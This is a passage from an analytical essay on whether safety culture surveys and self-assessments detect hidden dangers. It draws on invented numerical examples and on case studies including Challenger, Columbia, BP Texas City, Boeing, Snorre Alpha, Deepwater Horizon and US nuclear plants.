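One of those answers was that gastritis is not contagious, on which all 24 informants agreed. Most doctors at the time would have said the same. Researchers have since established that *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that spreads from person to person, causes much of the world's gastritis. The method was designed to identify what people in the informants' culture believed, and presumably it did. Matching answers like these would be of very little use to a safety assessor, who needs to know what is actually dangerous.

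### What safety questionnaires measure

So far T has been the true answer to the question the assessor cares about, but Guldenmund doubts that safety questionnaires ask that question. He calls them "quick" but also "dirty", since each answer contains much random noise. A large number of answers removes the noise, but only if the unwanted influences are unsystematic, meaning that they belong to e and not to B.

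Large samples are also hard to get because a culture develops among people who work together, and such groups are often small. In a crew of nine, with the same individual spread of 0.6, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.4 on each side of the average. The assessor can combine many crews to get a more precise average, but that average may not describe any group that shares a culture.

Guldenmund's main objection is that questionnaires collect what Schein called espoused values. Most studies of safety climate use factor analysis to find out which answers go together, and a factor about management turns up in roughly three-quarters of them, often as the most important one. He interprets it as a general feeling among the workforce about how well managers look after their safety. But considerate managers can still run a plant with a serious hazard that neither they nor their staff have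 recognised. He also cites a 2006 review by Clarke in which safety climate and safety performance had a correlation of at most 0.20, so one accounts for at most about 4 percent of the variation in the other. Accidents are rare and often go unreported, which would weaken any such correlation, but the figure gives little reason to treat a good survey result as proof of safety.

Guldenmund thinks asking people directly about the core of their culture is no use, because it is hidden from them too. He thinks they discover it only by comparing their culture with a different one. This may be a little too pessimistic, since the Norwegian railway managers could explain their own survey answers once DNV pointed out the pattern. Guldenmund would still keep questionnaires, but he regards the results as raw data that somebody has to interpret alongside interviews, documents and observation.

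### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

An organisation might try to avoid relying on opinions by counting hazards instead. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This technique, called capture–recapture, also works for hazards if two teams inspect a plant separately.

In another invented example, the first team finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The second team has therefore found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it finds 60 percent of all hazards, its 30 must be 60 percent of the total, and the total is 50. In general, the estimate is the number on the first list times the number on the second, divided by the number on both:

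40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two teams have found 46 different hazards between them, so only about four should remain. The plant's managers could understandably think the job is nearly done.

Then an outsider inspects the same plant and finds 25 hazards, only 10 of which are among the 46. The same formula gives:

46 × 25 / 10 = 115

The plant now has 61 known hazards and perhaps 54 unknown ones. The new estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A standard formula gives it a margin of error of about 42 either way, compared with about 5 for the first estimate. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two estimates.

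The first estimate depended on the assumption that the teams' findings were independent, so the second team was no more likely to find a hazard if the first team had found it. Two teams from the same plant probably break this assumption. They notice the same conspicuous hazards and overlook the same unfamiliar ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Suppose the plant has 115 hazards, of which employees can recognise 50. The inside teams' estimate of 50 is then correct for the hazards they can recognise but leaves out the other 65, and ten more inside teams would produce the same estimate.

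The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If the two inside teams had mostly searched different parts of the plant, they might have had only 5 hazards in common, and the estimate would have been 240. The overlap will also be too small, and the estimate too high, if an outsider reads the existing list and deliberately looks for something new, or counts trivial matters that the employees had sensibly ignored. The figure of 115 is therefore a reason to examine the outsider's 15 new hazards one by one, but it is not a reliable count of what is wrong with the plant.

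### What members can still find

Four hundred employees who agree may still be right, and if their shared error is small, their average is an excellent estimate. A steady shared error also cancels out when managers compare scores over time. If the invented plant scores 3.7 this year and 3.4 next year, and B has not changed, the true level has fallen by 0.3 and the managers should find out why. But B may change too. After a long period without accidents, people may grow more confident and give higher ratings even though the plant is no safer.

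Members can also find an error that only some of them share. Suppose that 40 of the 400 employees work in maintenance and do not hold the mistaken assumption, so they give an average rating of 2.5 while the other 360 average 3.7. The overall average falls only to 3.58, and r_wg is still a respectable 0.76. Anyone who looks only at those two numbers will miss the disagreement, but if the team compares departments, it will find a gap of 1.2 points, about twelve times its uncertainty. The survey doesn't show which department is right, but the team has a good reason to talk to maintenance.

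Even when everybody holds the same assumption, some facts do not depend on it. A faulty valve will stick however reliable the workforce thinks it is. The plant's own incident files can also contradict what its staff believe, as they did in the IAEA's example about following procedures. Such a fact can correct the assumption only if the member who comes across it takes it seriously, and a strong assumption makes it easy to explain away.

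## Does everyone miss the danger, or do some see it and go unheard?

After a disaster, investigators usually find people who had noticed warning signs. This is a problem for the idea of a shared blind spot, which requires that every member missed the danger. It makes self-assessment more promising, because an assessment can at least find a worried employee. The best-known theories mostly describe groups that go wrong together, but real accidents fit that pattern less consistently.

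### How a group comes to miss a danger together

Turner based his account on public inquiry reports, starting with three British disasters. As *Barry Turner* describes it, an organisation begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions that fit those beliefs. During an "incubation period", events that contradict the beliefs build up, and people overlook or misunderstand them. This period lasted for years in the first three cases. Another event then triggers the disaster, rescuers improvise, and the organisation eventually changes its beliefs.

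Turner blamed rigid beliefs, information that is hard to handle, outdated precautions, a reluctance to fear the worst, and "decoys", which are smaller problems that distract people from a bigger one. He also found that organisations disregarded complaints from outsiders. Since those outsiders had complained, "unnoticed" in this theory often means unnoticed by the people in charge. Turner seems to have been aware of this, since he wrote that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise while others see the situation differently.

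The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how experts can examine a warning sign carefully and still stop treating it as a warning. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings failed to seal. NASA had known about problems with the joint since 1977. In her 1996 book on the launch decision, Vaughan found the same cycle again and again:

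1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as an eroded O-ring in a booster recovered after a flight.
2. They officially record it as a problem.
3. They review the evidence and conclude that the joint would still seal.
4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back safely.

The next review then starts from the erosion accepted at the last one. Suppose, for illustration, that each review accepts 20 percent more erosion than the one before. After six reviews, the accepted erosion will have roughly tripled (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), although nobody has approved a large increase. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". A self-assessment that only compares this year's results with last year's could drift in the same way.

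Her account conflicts with the one that the press and the presidential commission on the accident had settled on, in which managers under pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan's main aim was to refute that story. She examined cases in which managers had supposedly broken NASA's rules, but ended up calling them "alleged" violations, as she explained in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. The dispute matters for self-assessment because a good interviewer might get managers to admit to a risk they knowingly took, but managers who have normalised the risk will honestly report that the system is working and will have paperwork that supports them.

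### Groupthink and its critics

Before Vaughan's book, the usual psychological explanation for Challenger was groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972 that members of a close-knit group may care so much about harmony that they stop examining their decisions properly. He listed eight symptoms, including overconfidence, collective rationalisation, self-censorship and stereotyping of outsiders. Social scientists found these symptoms in the Challenger decision, according to the magazine Astronomy. The engineers who warned about the cold were outsiders, employed by another firm, and NASA could have been overconfident because it had never lost an astronaut in flight.

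The theory doesn't fit this case very well. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that 34 people in three locations prepared for a conference call on the night before the launch. They argued for more than two hours, which one wouldn't expect of a small group protecting its harmony. NASA had also been accepting O-ring damage for years, through formal reviews with many different participants, so the mood of one meeting can't explain much of that acceptance.

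In a 1993 review, Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller raised the more general objection that most of the support for groupthink came from looking back at fiascos, without comparing how groups made good decisions. Overconfidence is easy to find in a group that has just been proved wrong, but a group whose launch succeeded may have been equally confident, and nobody goes back to check it for symptoms of groupthink.

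Self-censorship is the part of the theory most worth keeping, because it can happen without a close-knit group.

### When everybody doubts and nobody says so

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately reject a belief but each thinks that the others accept it. Suppose 20 engineers meet to discuss a valve, and 14 of them privately doubt that it is safe. Each doubter sees 19 calm colleagues and concludes that the doubt is probably a misunderstanding. So the doubter stays calm too, which gives the other 13 another reason to keep quiet, and the minutes record that nobody objected.

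From outside, this looks like a shared blind spot. The team can tell the two apart by asking each engineer anonymously, "Do you think the valve is safe?" and "How many of your 19 colleagues do you think would say yes?" In the example, only six people say yes to the first question, but a typical answer to the second might be 17. If the engineers shared a blind spot, nearly all of them would say yes to the first question too.

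This is probably the easiest kind of failure for a self-assessment to detect, because it takes no outside knowledge of valves. But people have to believe the survey is anonymous, and somebody has to think to ask about the valve. A general question about whether colleagues value safety could miss the problem.

### What the shuttle engineers said

The conference call before the Challenger launch took place because forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a joint failure could cost lives.

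NASA managers challenged the recommendation. The engineers had only a few data points, and gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* concludes that the engineers had too little data to persuade the managers. Thiokol's managers then discussed the matter privately and withdrew the recommendation. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

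Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how faith in the backup O-ring weakened a firm "no-go below 53°F" to a statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument. Vaughan's term for this is "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains as a lack of communication between the layers of NASA's administration.

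At least two beliefs were involved. For years, nearly everyone who worked on the boosters, including engineers who later objected to the launch, accepted that some erosion was tolerable. That comes close to a shared blind spot, although they all knew about the erosion and missed only how dangerous it was. A handful of people doubted the other belief, that the joint would also hold in freezing weather. They said so but lost the argument.

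Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on 10 percent of the flights for which the board had visible evidence. Because foam loss had never destroyed a shuttle before, NASA had come to accept it. Vaughan writes that in both cases technical experts had "defined risk away" for years.

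The board's account strongly supports Vaughan's theory, but it isn't independent confirmation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the board's report.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite or ground-based pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The engineers couldn't rule out serious damage, but they did not know that the wing had a hole in it. In both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when the burden should have been on managers to prove its safety.

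### Texas City, where the survey worked

BP's Texas City refinery is the hardest case to explain by a shared blind spot. In late 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned a safety culture assessment because he wanted the "brutal facts". Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors. They reported in January 2005, and on 23 March an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

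The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists what the consultants Telos had found. Employees reported that production pressure, time pressure and understaffing were the main causes of accidents. They described equipment in poor condition and too little money for inspection and training. The consultants recorded "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such worry among the people "closest to the valve". Senior contractors told them about hazards not found at other plants in the area. According to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, the workers also ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest.

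People inside the refinery had also recognised the danger. In November 2004 its leaders showed all the supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". In February 2005 the safety manager wrote in an email that the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that somebody would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

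The warnings also reached people with power. The refinery's leaders accepted the Telos findings, and in February they presented them to visiting BP executives and asked them to restore more of the money that BP had cut from the 2005 budget. But on 17 March, in the same message that summarised the survey for his supervisors, the refinery's manager wrote that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever". He was referring to the recordable injury rate, which was about a third of the industry average. One BP vice-president said that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not because the injury rate had improved.

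The injury rate was a decoy in Turner's sense. It mostly counts slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with the risk of a refinery exploding. Workers complained that managers were "too worried about seat belts". Over the same period, leaks and spills rose from 399 to 607 a year, according to figures the CSB takes from the Baker Panel, a later independent review of BP's US refineries. If the executives had a blind spot about the refinery's overall condition, much of the workforce did not share it.

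None of the Telos findings that the CSB lists mentions the equipment that failed, a distillation tower. On the day of the explosion, operators restarting a unit overfilled the tower, and flammable liquid escaped. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. The refinery's formal hazard analysis had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible.

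Workers at Texas City therefore feared a catastrophe, but as far as the records show, hardly anyone worried about the tower that caused it. An assessment that covered only general feelings about safety would have correctly found that the refinery was dangerous, but it would not have identified the tower as a hazard.

### Boeing and the "disconnect"

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety management. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, chose the 24 panel members. They came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, universities, other manufacturers and trade unions, including those for Boeing's machinists and engineers. The panel began work in March 2023 and published its findings in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport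 Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

The title refers to the FAA's practice of letting Boeing employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. More than 1,000 people at Boeing did this work. They are supposed to act independently of the company that pays them, so the panel was particularly interested in whether they could raise a problem safely.

Panel members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviews covered six company sites and included everyone from line workers to a board member. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

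The panel's most widely noticed finding was a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. The panel doesn't quantify this disconnect or report how many interviewees gave each answer. Part of the evidence is that many employees did not know about the company's safety culture programme or could not explain terms such as "just culture". This is a weak sign of danger, since a mechanic can know which bolts are missing without knowing these terms.

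Boeing launched a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that the company systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. Some employees hesitated to report because the managers who decided on pay and promotion could end up investigating complaints from their own part of the company. Some employees who did work on the FAA's behalf said that their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns about interference.

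Boeing and the two unions had conducted the seven surveys. The FAA panel sorted the responses into positive and negative, but it does not publish the results of Boeing's surveys or compare them with the unions' results. The panel cites the union surveys as evidence for two of its findings and cites Boeing's for none. So the report does not show whether Boeing's surveys missed the distrust, or picked it up and managers did little about it. The panel also asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect the independence of people doing the FAA's work were effective, but Boeing did not provide any.

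Some employees mentioned in interviews that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more careful. The unions, which may have had grievances unrelated to safety, had seats on the panel and supplied some of its evidence. But the panel's complaints about reporting are specific and don't depend on the union surveys alone.

The report also describes how Boeing lost influence and expertise in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, through years of reorganisation and downsizing. A company can develop a blind spot this way, because if the people who would have noticed a confusing cockpit display have left, those who remain may not realise they are missing anything.

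### What a better internal assessment could have caught

The distinction between unseen, untransmitted and unspoken dangers does not cover Texas City, where employees saw the general danger, talked about it and got the message to executives. A fourth category is needed for unheeded dangers. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) similarly lists risk denial as well as structural obstacles to communication among information failures.

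| Case | Who knew what | Type | What an internal assessment could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger: O-ring erosion | Engineers and managers knew about it and thought it tolerable | Unseen as a danger | Compared the damage with the original design standard, not with the last flight |
| Challenger: cold weather | Thiokol engineers objected, managers overruled them, and top officials never heard | Unheeded, then untransmitted | Followed earlier concerns about the joint to see how far up they got |
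| Columbia: foam strike | Engineers wanted pictures and managers refused; one engineer kept his strongest objection to himself | Unheeded and unspoken | Found out beforehand whether engineers felt able to go over a manager's head |
| Texas City: general condition | Workers, local managers and visiting executives had all heard about it | Unheeded | Nothing more, since the assessment had already found it |
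| Texas City: tower overfilling | Operators and managers did not report or review it | Unseen as a danger | Checked the computer records of past startups |
| Boeing: safety reporting | Employees distrusted Speak Up and told managers, who may not have passed it on | Unspoken and untransmitted | Asked about trust in the system and traced a sample of concerns |

These labels are rough. Operators at Texas City, for example, may have worried about the tower privately, which would make the danger unspoken. According to the plant's own business plan, people were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". The Challenger and Columbia cases also changed type as the information moved from one group to another.

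Self-assessment is most promising for the unspoken and untransmitted cases. A team can send out an anonymous questionnaire, and it can also pick 20 concerns that employees have raised and find out what happened to each. Unseen dangers are much harder to assess from inside. Both examples in the table had left physical or electronic traces that insiders could have checked, but people who have come to accept a risk as normal have no reason to look.

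A better questionnaire would not help when people already see a danger but their warnings are ignored. At Texas City, the results needed to reach someone who had the authority to shut down equipment or spend money and who did not already believe that a low injury rate meant a safe refinery. Even if only a few members share a blind spot, a danger that everyone else sees can go unfixed if those few control the budget.

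### Somebody had always worried

Except at Boeing, this evidence consists of warnings that people identified after the event, and hindsight makes such warnings look better than they were. Suppose a plant has 1,000 employees, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of having complained about any given piece of equipment, whether or not it is dangerous. Whichever piece eventually fails, the chance that at least one employee had complained about it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 percent. Investigators will almost certainly find someone who seems to have predicted the failure, even though the complaints were unrelated to the danger.

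Warnings are useful evidence only if people give them more often about things that fail than about things that don't. Inquiries rarely check this. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* quotes, complained that investigators examine only systems that failed, not similar ones that kept working. Turner himself cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly using knowledge they did not have.

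The Telos report meets this test better than most. The consultants wrote it before the explosion, drew on more than a thousand people, and found an unusual level of fear compared with other organisations they had seen. But nobody has counted the refineries that received an equally grim report and never exploded. The Thiokol engineers gave a specific warning the night before the launch, naming the part, the mechanism and the temperature. To judge how unreasonable it was to overrule them, though, we would want to know how many other last-minute objections NASA had overruled without harm.

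A danger can also look unseen because an inquiry questioned the wrong people, just as it can look obvious because the inquiry found one old memo. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that working engineers were under-represented at the Challenger hearings. The commission had mostly ignored Leon Ray, the NASA engineer most closely involved with the booster joints.

The fuselage failure on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 is probably the best example of a danger that experts did not see. Downer explains that engineers expected any crack in the aircraft's skin to grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch it. They had not realised that a row of tiny cracks between rivets could suddenly join into one longer than 40 inches, the most the design could withstand. Even in this case, accident investigators found a passenger who had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but had told no one. That sighting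 does not show that the industry knew about the danger.

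## Have safety culture assessments foreseen the accidents that followed?

The most direct test of an assessment is to compare it with a careful investigation of an accident that happened soon afterwards. This is seldom possible because serious accidents are rare and most organisations assess their culture only every few years. At Texas City, consultants warned of a catastrophe in their report. Assessments of a Norwegian oil platform, a Dutch helicopter squadron and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig were more reassuring. Researchers or consultants were involved in all of these assessments, so none was fully a self-assessment, but all relied on what members said about their own workplace.

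### Snorre Alpha

Snorre Alpha is a floating oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by the Norwegian company Statoil. Its workers answered a safety culture survey in 2003, and the researcher Trond Kongsvik wrote up the results. On 28 November 2004, a crew was pulling pipe out of an old well, which created suction that drew gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through damaged casing and rose through the sea under the platform.

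Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, an account for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes how helicopters took most of the 216 people on board to safety while 35 stayed to fight the blowout. They stopped it the next morning by pumping heavy mud into the well, when their mud tanks were almost empty. Nobody died, but Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority considered it one of the most serious incidents in Norwegian waters and thought only luck had prevented a major accident.

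The safety researcher Stian Antonsen later compared the survey with the investigations. *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we* (Strauch, 2015) reports two main discrepancies. Before the blowout, workers believed that people on the platform followed procedures and reported incidents. The investigation found considerably less of both, as did questionnaires and interviews after the blowout. *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* (Oil & Gas Journal) reports that Statoil's internal inquiry also blamed "a failure to observe governing documentation", poor planning and a poor appreciation of the risk.

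Antonsen suggested that the workers had become complacent and developed a "blind spot". They may have, but some people seem to have seen problems. Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) summarises a longer study that the company carried out with a university research unit. It concluded that the organisation had not sufficiently welcomed "professional objections and critical questions", which suggests that somebody had objections. The platform's chief safety delegate compared Snorre Alpha to a supercharged car with the accelerator right down and too little maintenance, although he said this after the blowout.

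The survey may also have covered the wrong people. The regulator found 28 breaches of the regulations, 21 of which occurred on land while staff were planning the work. Workers on the platform could hardly have reported mistakes that office staff made later.

Statoil took over the platform in January 2003, as its third operator in just over three years, and in its study Statoil blamed slow integration and poorly understood reorganisation. Some of what the survey described may therefore have changed by the blowout in November 2004. But the earliest breach dated from more than a year before the blowout, so breaches had already begun at around the time of the survey.

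### Thirty-one answers and a light post

In September 2013, members of a helicopter squadron in the Royal Netherlands Air Force answered a safety culture survey. In October, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while the crew looked for a place to park after a training mission. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares the survey with the accident report. Boskeljon-Horst works at air force headquarters, so the assessment was partly internal, but a separate committee investigated the accident.

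The survey had 28 items, each with five descriptions of how a squadron might behave. Each description represented one level of a maturity ladder, but they were in random order and respondents didn't know which level each represented. They chose the description that best fitted their own squadron. Of the squadron's 76 members, 31 answered. The researchers then matched the findings in the accident report to the same topics and levels.

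| Topic | Most common answer to one of the items | What the accident report described | Did they match, according to the researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | Crews are trusted to recognise when a rule is in doubt (63%) | The crew used non-standard radio calls and made a turn without clearance | No |
| Mission against safety | Safety is part of every aspect of my job (52%) | Nobody wrote a report on the inspection of the site, and nobody saw the light posts as a danger | No |
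| Openness | Sharing mistakes is standard practice (50%) | The copilot noticed the light post and didn't mention it | No |
| Own limitations | Watching one another for stress and fatigue is part of the job (73%) | The copilot was irritated, and a tent and some bystanders distracted the crew | No |
| Learning lessons | Nothing changes after a safety report (39%) | A similar accident had happened three years earlier | Partly |
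| Empowerment | Everyone can judge what is safe and act on it (87%) | The crew rejected a parking spot as too tight and chose another | Yes |

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey had little predictive value, and that any it had was "inverse". In their view, traits rated as mature on the ladder, such as empowerment, helped cause the accident. The crew had refused the spot a ground guide offered, carried on without him and hit the post while turning towards a spot they had chosen themselves.

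The disagreement about rules is smaller than it looks. Respondents said that the squadron's crews depart from the rules when they see fit, and this crew did so. Respondents also said that crews do this for the sake of safety, which doesn't seem to explain the radio calls. The ladder's designers had placed this freedom to depart from the rules on the top rung. Four of the six findings that the researchers list under rule-breaking only state what the rules were or that people had to follow them.

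The evidence that the accident came from putting the mission ahead of safety is also weak. The mission was over by then, and a crew can overlook a light post without putting the mission first. This crew had already rejected the first parking spot because they thought it was unsafe.

The survey also contained warnings that the researchers' method played down. They used the most common answer to each item to describe the culture, because they held that a culture consists of what most members share. On another item about missions, 38 percent chose the most favourable description. But 19 percent said that crews took more risks as time passed since the last incident, and 16 percent said that people would rather take a risk than cancel a training mission. Together, these two worrying answers were almost as common as the best one. Similarly, 32 percent said that people broke rules that were meant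 to be unbreakable on paper, and that managers didn't always keep their word when there was an operational advantage to gain. The most common answer may be a good guide to a shared assumption, but a safety manager would also want to know that about a third of respondents gave worrying answers.

The most common answer to one item on learning lessons was at the lowest level of the scale. This result fits the investigators' finding about the earlier accident and is the closest in the study to a successful prediction.

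Other features of the study also weaken the comparison. The accident report covers one crew on one afternoon, while the survey was about the whole squadron. The researchers already had the survey results when they assigned the accident findings to topics. They also placed nine of the eleven findings about personal limitations on the lowest level, "pathological". One of these was the copilot's irritation with the ground guide, which most people would feel in that situation, whatever their squadron's culture.

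### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Transocean, which owned the rig, had commissioned a review of safety culture across its North American division after four fatal incidents. Consultants from Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, visited the rig in the weeks before the explosion.

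Published accounts of the findings differ considerably. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) quotes passages that call the rig's safety culture "robust, largely fair, and inclusive". It reports that almost everyone felt able to raise a safety concern and expected action if the problem could be handled on the rig. *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010), a New York Times article, reports that many workers feared reprisals for reporting mistakes. They "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", and some thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over maintenance.

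Both accounts may be accurate. The workers also said they had little influence at divisional or corporate level, and a person can trust the supervisor on the rig and still fear the company. But someone who read only the overall verdict would have learned that the culture was relatively strong and missed the complaints about maintenance.

The CSB thinks the reviewers didn't uncover the crew's basic assumptions. The crew felt good about safety because few of them had been hurt badly enough to miss work. But a low injury rate is weak evidence of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and major leaks. BP's executives had made the same mistake about Texas City. The crew also believed that Transocean's method for planning risky work was sound, but the CSB found that people had not put it into practice properly at Macondo.

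A separate, more specific assessment of the rig's equipment found, according to Urbina, that nobody had fully inspected key parts since 2000, although guidelines required an inspection every three to five years. These included parts of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that is meant to seal a well in an emergency but failed to seal this one. Asking the crew how they felt about safety would not have revealed the date of the last full inspection.

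Even a perfect culture report might have come too late to prevent the explosion, because the summary of the division's review that the CSB cites is dated 2 July 2010, more than ten weeks afterwards.

After Texas City, the Baker Panel assessed BP's safety culture and found that the company had emphasised personal safety and had not made process safety a core value at its US refineries. The CSB later found much the same emphasis at Macondo. This supports the panel's assessment, although its members had examined refineries rather than drilling and already had one disaster to learn from.

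In 2011, BP commissioned another assessment for the court case over the oil spill. The organisational scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe concluded that BP had created "a well elaborated safety culture", citing the company's efforts to reflect on incidents and learn from them. The CSB objected that she had not assessed whether people at Macondo followed BP's policies. Even experts who study an accident afterwards can evidently disagree about what the culture was like.

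### Would a useful survey look useless?

Perrow's complaint about inquiries applies here too, because researchers chose these cases because they ended in accidents. Strauch describes another such case, in which a ship hit a highway bridge after audits of its safety management had found only minor problems. Cases chosen this way would make assessments look bad even if assessments generally worked.

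Suppose 100 squadrons take a survey, and 80 get a high rating and 20 a low one. Suppose too that the survey is useful, so a squadron with a high rating has a 5 percent chance of an accident in the following year and one with a low rating has a 10 percent chance. On average, the highly rated squadrons will have four accidents (5 percent of 80) and the others two (10 percent of 20). A researcher who studies only the accidents will find that two-thirds of them followed a high rating, although squadrons with a high rating had half the risk of the others.

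To establish inverse prediction, a researcher would have to show that squadrons with high ratings have more accidents than squadrons with low ones. The Dutch study covers one squadron and Antonsen's covers one platform, so neither can show this. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest that researchers also test their instruments in situations where nothing went wrong.

The cases better support a more modest claim, that an assessment can miss or misread an existing weakness. This claim doesn't depend on counting accidents. If workers on Snorre Alpha were ignoring procedures in 2003 while saying they followed them, the survey was wrong on that point and would have been wrong even if no blowout had followed.

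The claim still depends on the investigators being right. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues follow Antonsen in treating the accident report as the more accurate description, because investigators are thorough and have nothing to gain from flattering anyone. But investigators also know that an accident followed. The copilot saw the light post and judged that it was far enough away. Crews presumably make the same judgement many times a year, and nobody calls it a lack of openness when no accident follows.

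Investigators may also look for a bad culture because they have an accident to explain. The National Academies note that inquiries into disasters have often named culture as the cause, and Strauch quotes a 2007 journal editorial that calls this "convenient". Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, blame a culture of "business performance optimization" for creating the conditions for the Snorre Alpha blowout, but they also credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. An assessor who had praised that crew in 2003 would therefore have been partly right.

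One remedy would be to send the same investigators to a squadron that had not had an accident, without telling them this, and see whether they found as many non-standard radio calls.

### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Studies of many workplaces avoid the selection problem because they include workplaces that had no accident. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) covered 63 nuclear power sites, 97 percent of those operating in the United States. Koves worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and the other two for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the plants. In the summer of 2010, a random sample of staff at each site received an invitation to an online survey, and 2,876 people gave usable answers, about 46 per site.

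The final version had 60 items, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in the same year and the next. In this selection of their results, a negative correlation means that sites with higher survey scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks a correlation that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real link.

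| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Inspectors' findings on how the site identifies and fixes problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Injuries to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score passed this test. Chance would produce about one, so the survey measured something real. Some of the measures aren't fully independent of the survey, because staff can both answer it and complain to the regulator, but reactor shutdowns and chemical impurities don't depend on anyone's opinion.

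The relationship is still loose. A correlation can be turned into a rough probability if both quantities follow a bell curve. The chance that a site in the lower half of the survey scores is also in the worse half for a given problem is then:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation without its minus sign, and the arcsine is in radians. For reactor shutdowns in the following year, r is 0.27 and the chance is about 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Shutdowns are too rare to follow a bell curve closely, so this figure is only a guide. With 63 sites, the correlation is also uncertain, and its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.02 to −0.49. A regulator could reasonably use such a survey to help decide which sites to visit first, but not to rule out a visit.

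The items staff agreed with most, those about personal responsibility, were among the least informative. One example was "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average answer to these items was 6.54 out of 7, with very little variation, and it did not correlate significantly with most of the performance measures. Items about a questioning attitude were much more informative. Sites where staff thought their colleagues promptly reported problems had fewer complaints to the regulator, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. People probably judge their colleagues more frankly than themselves.

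### Injuries are not disasters

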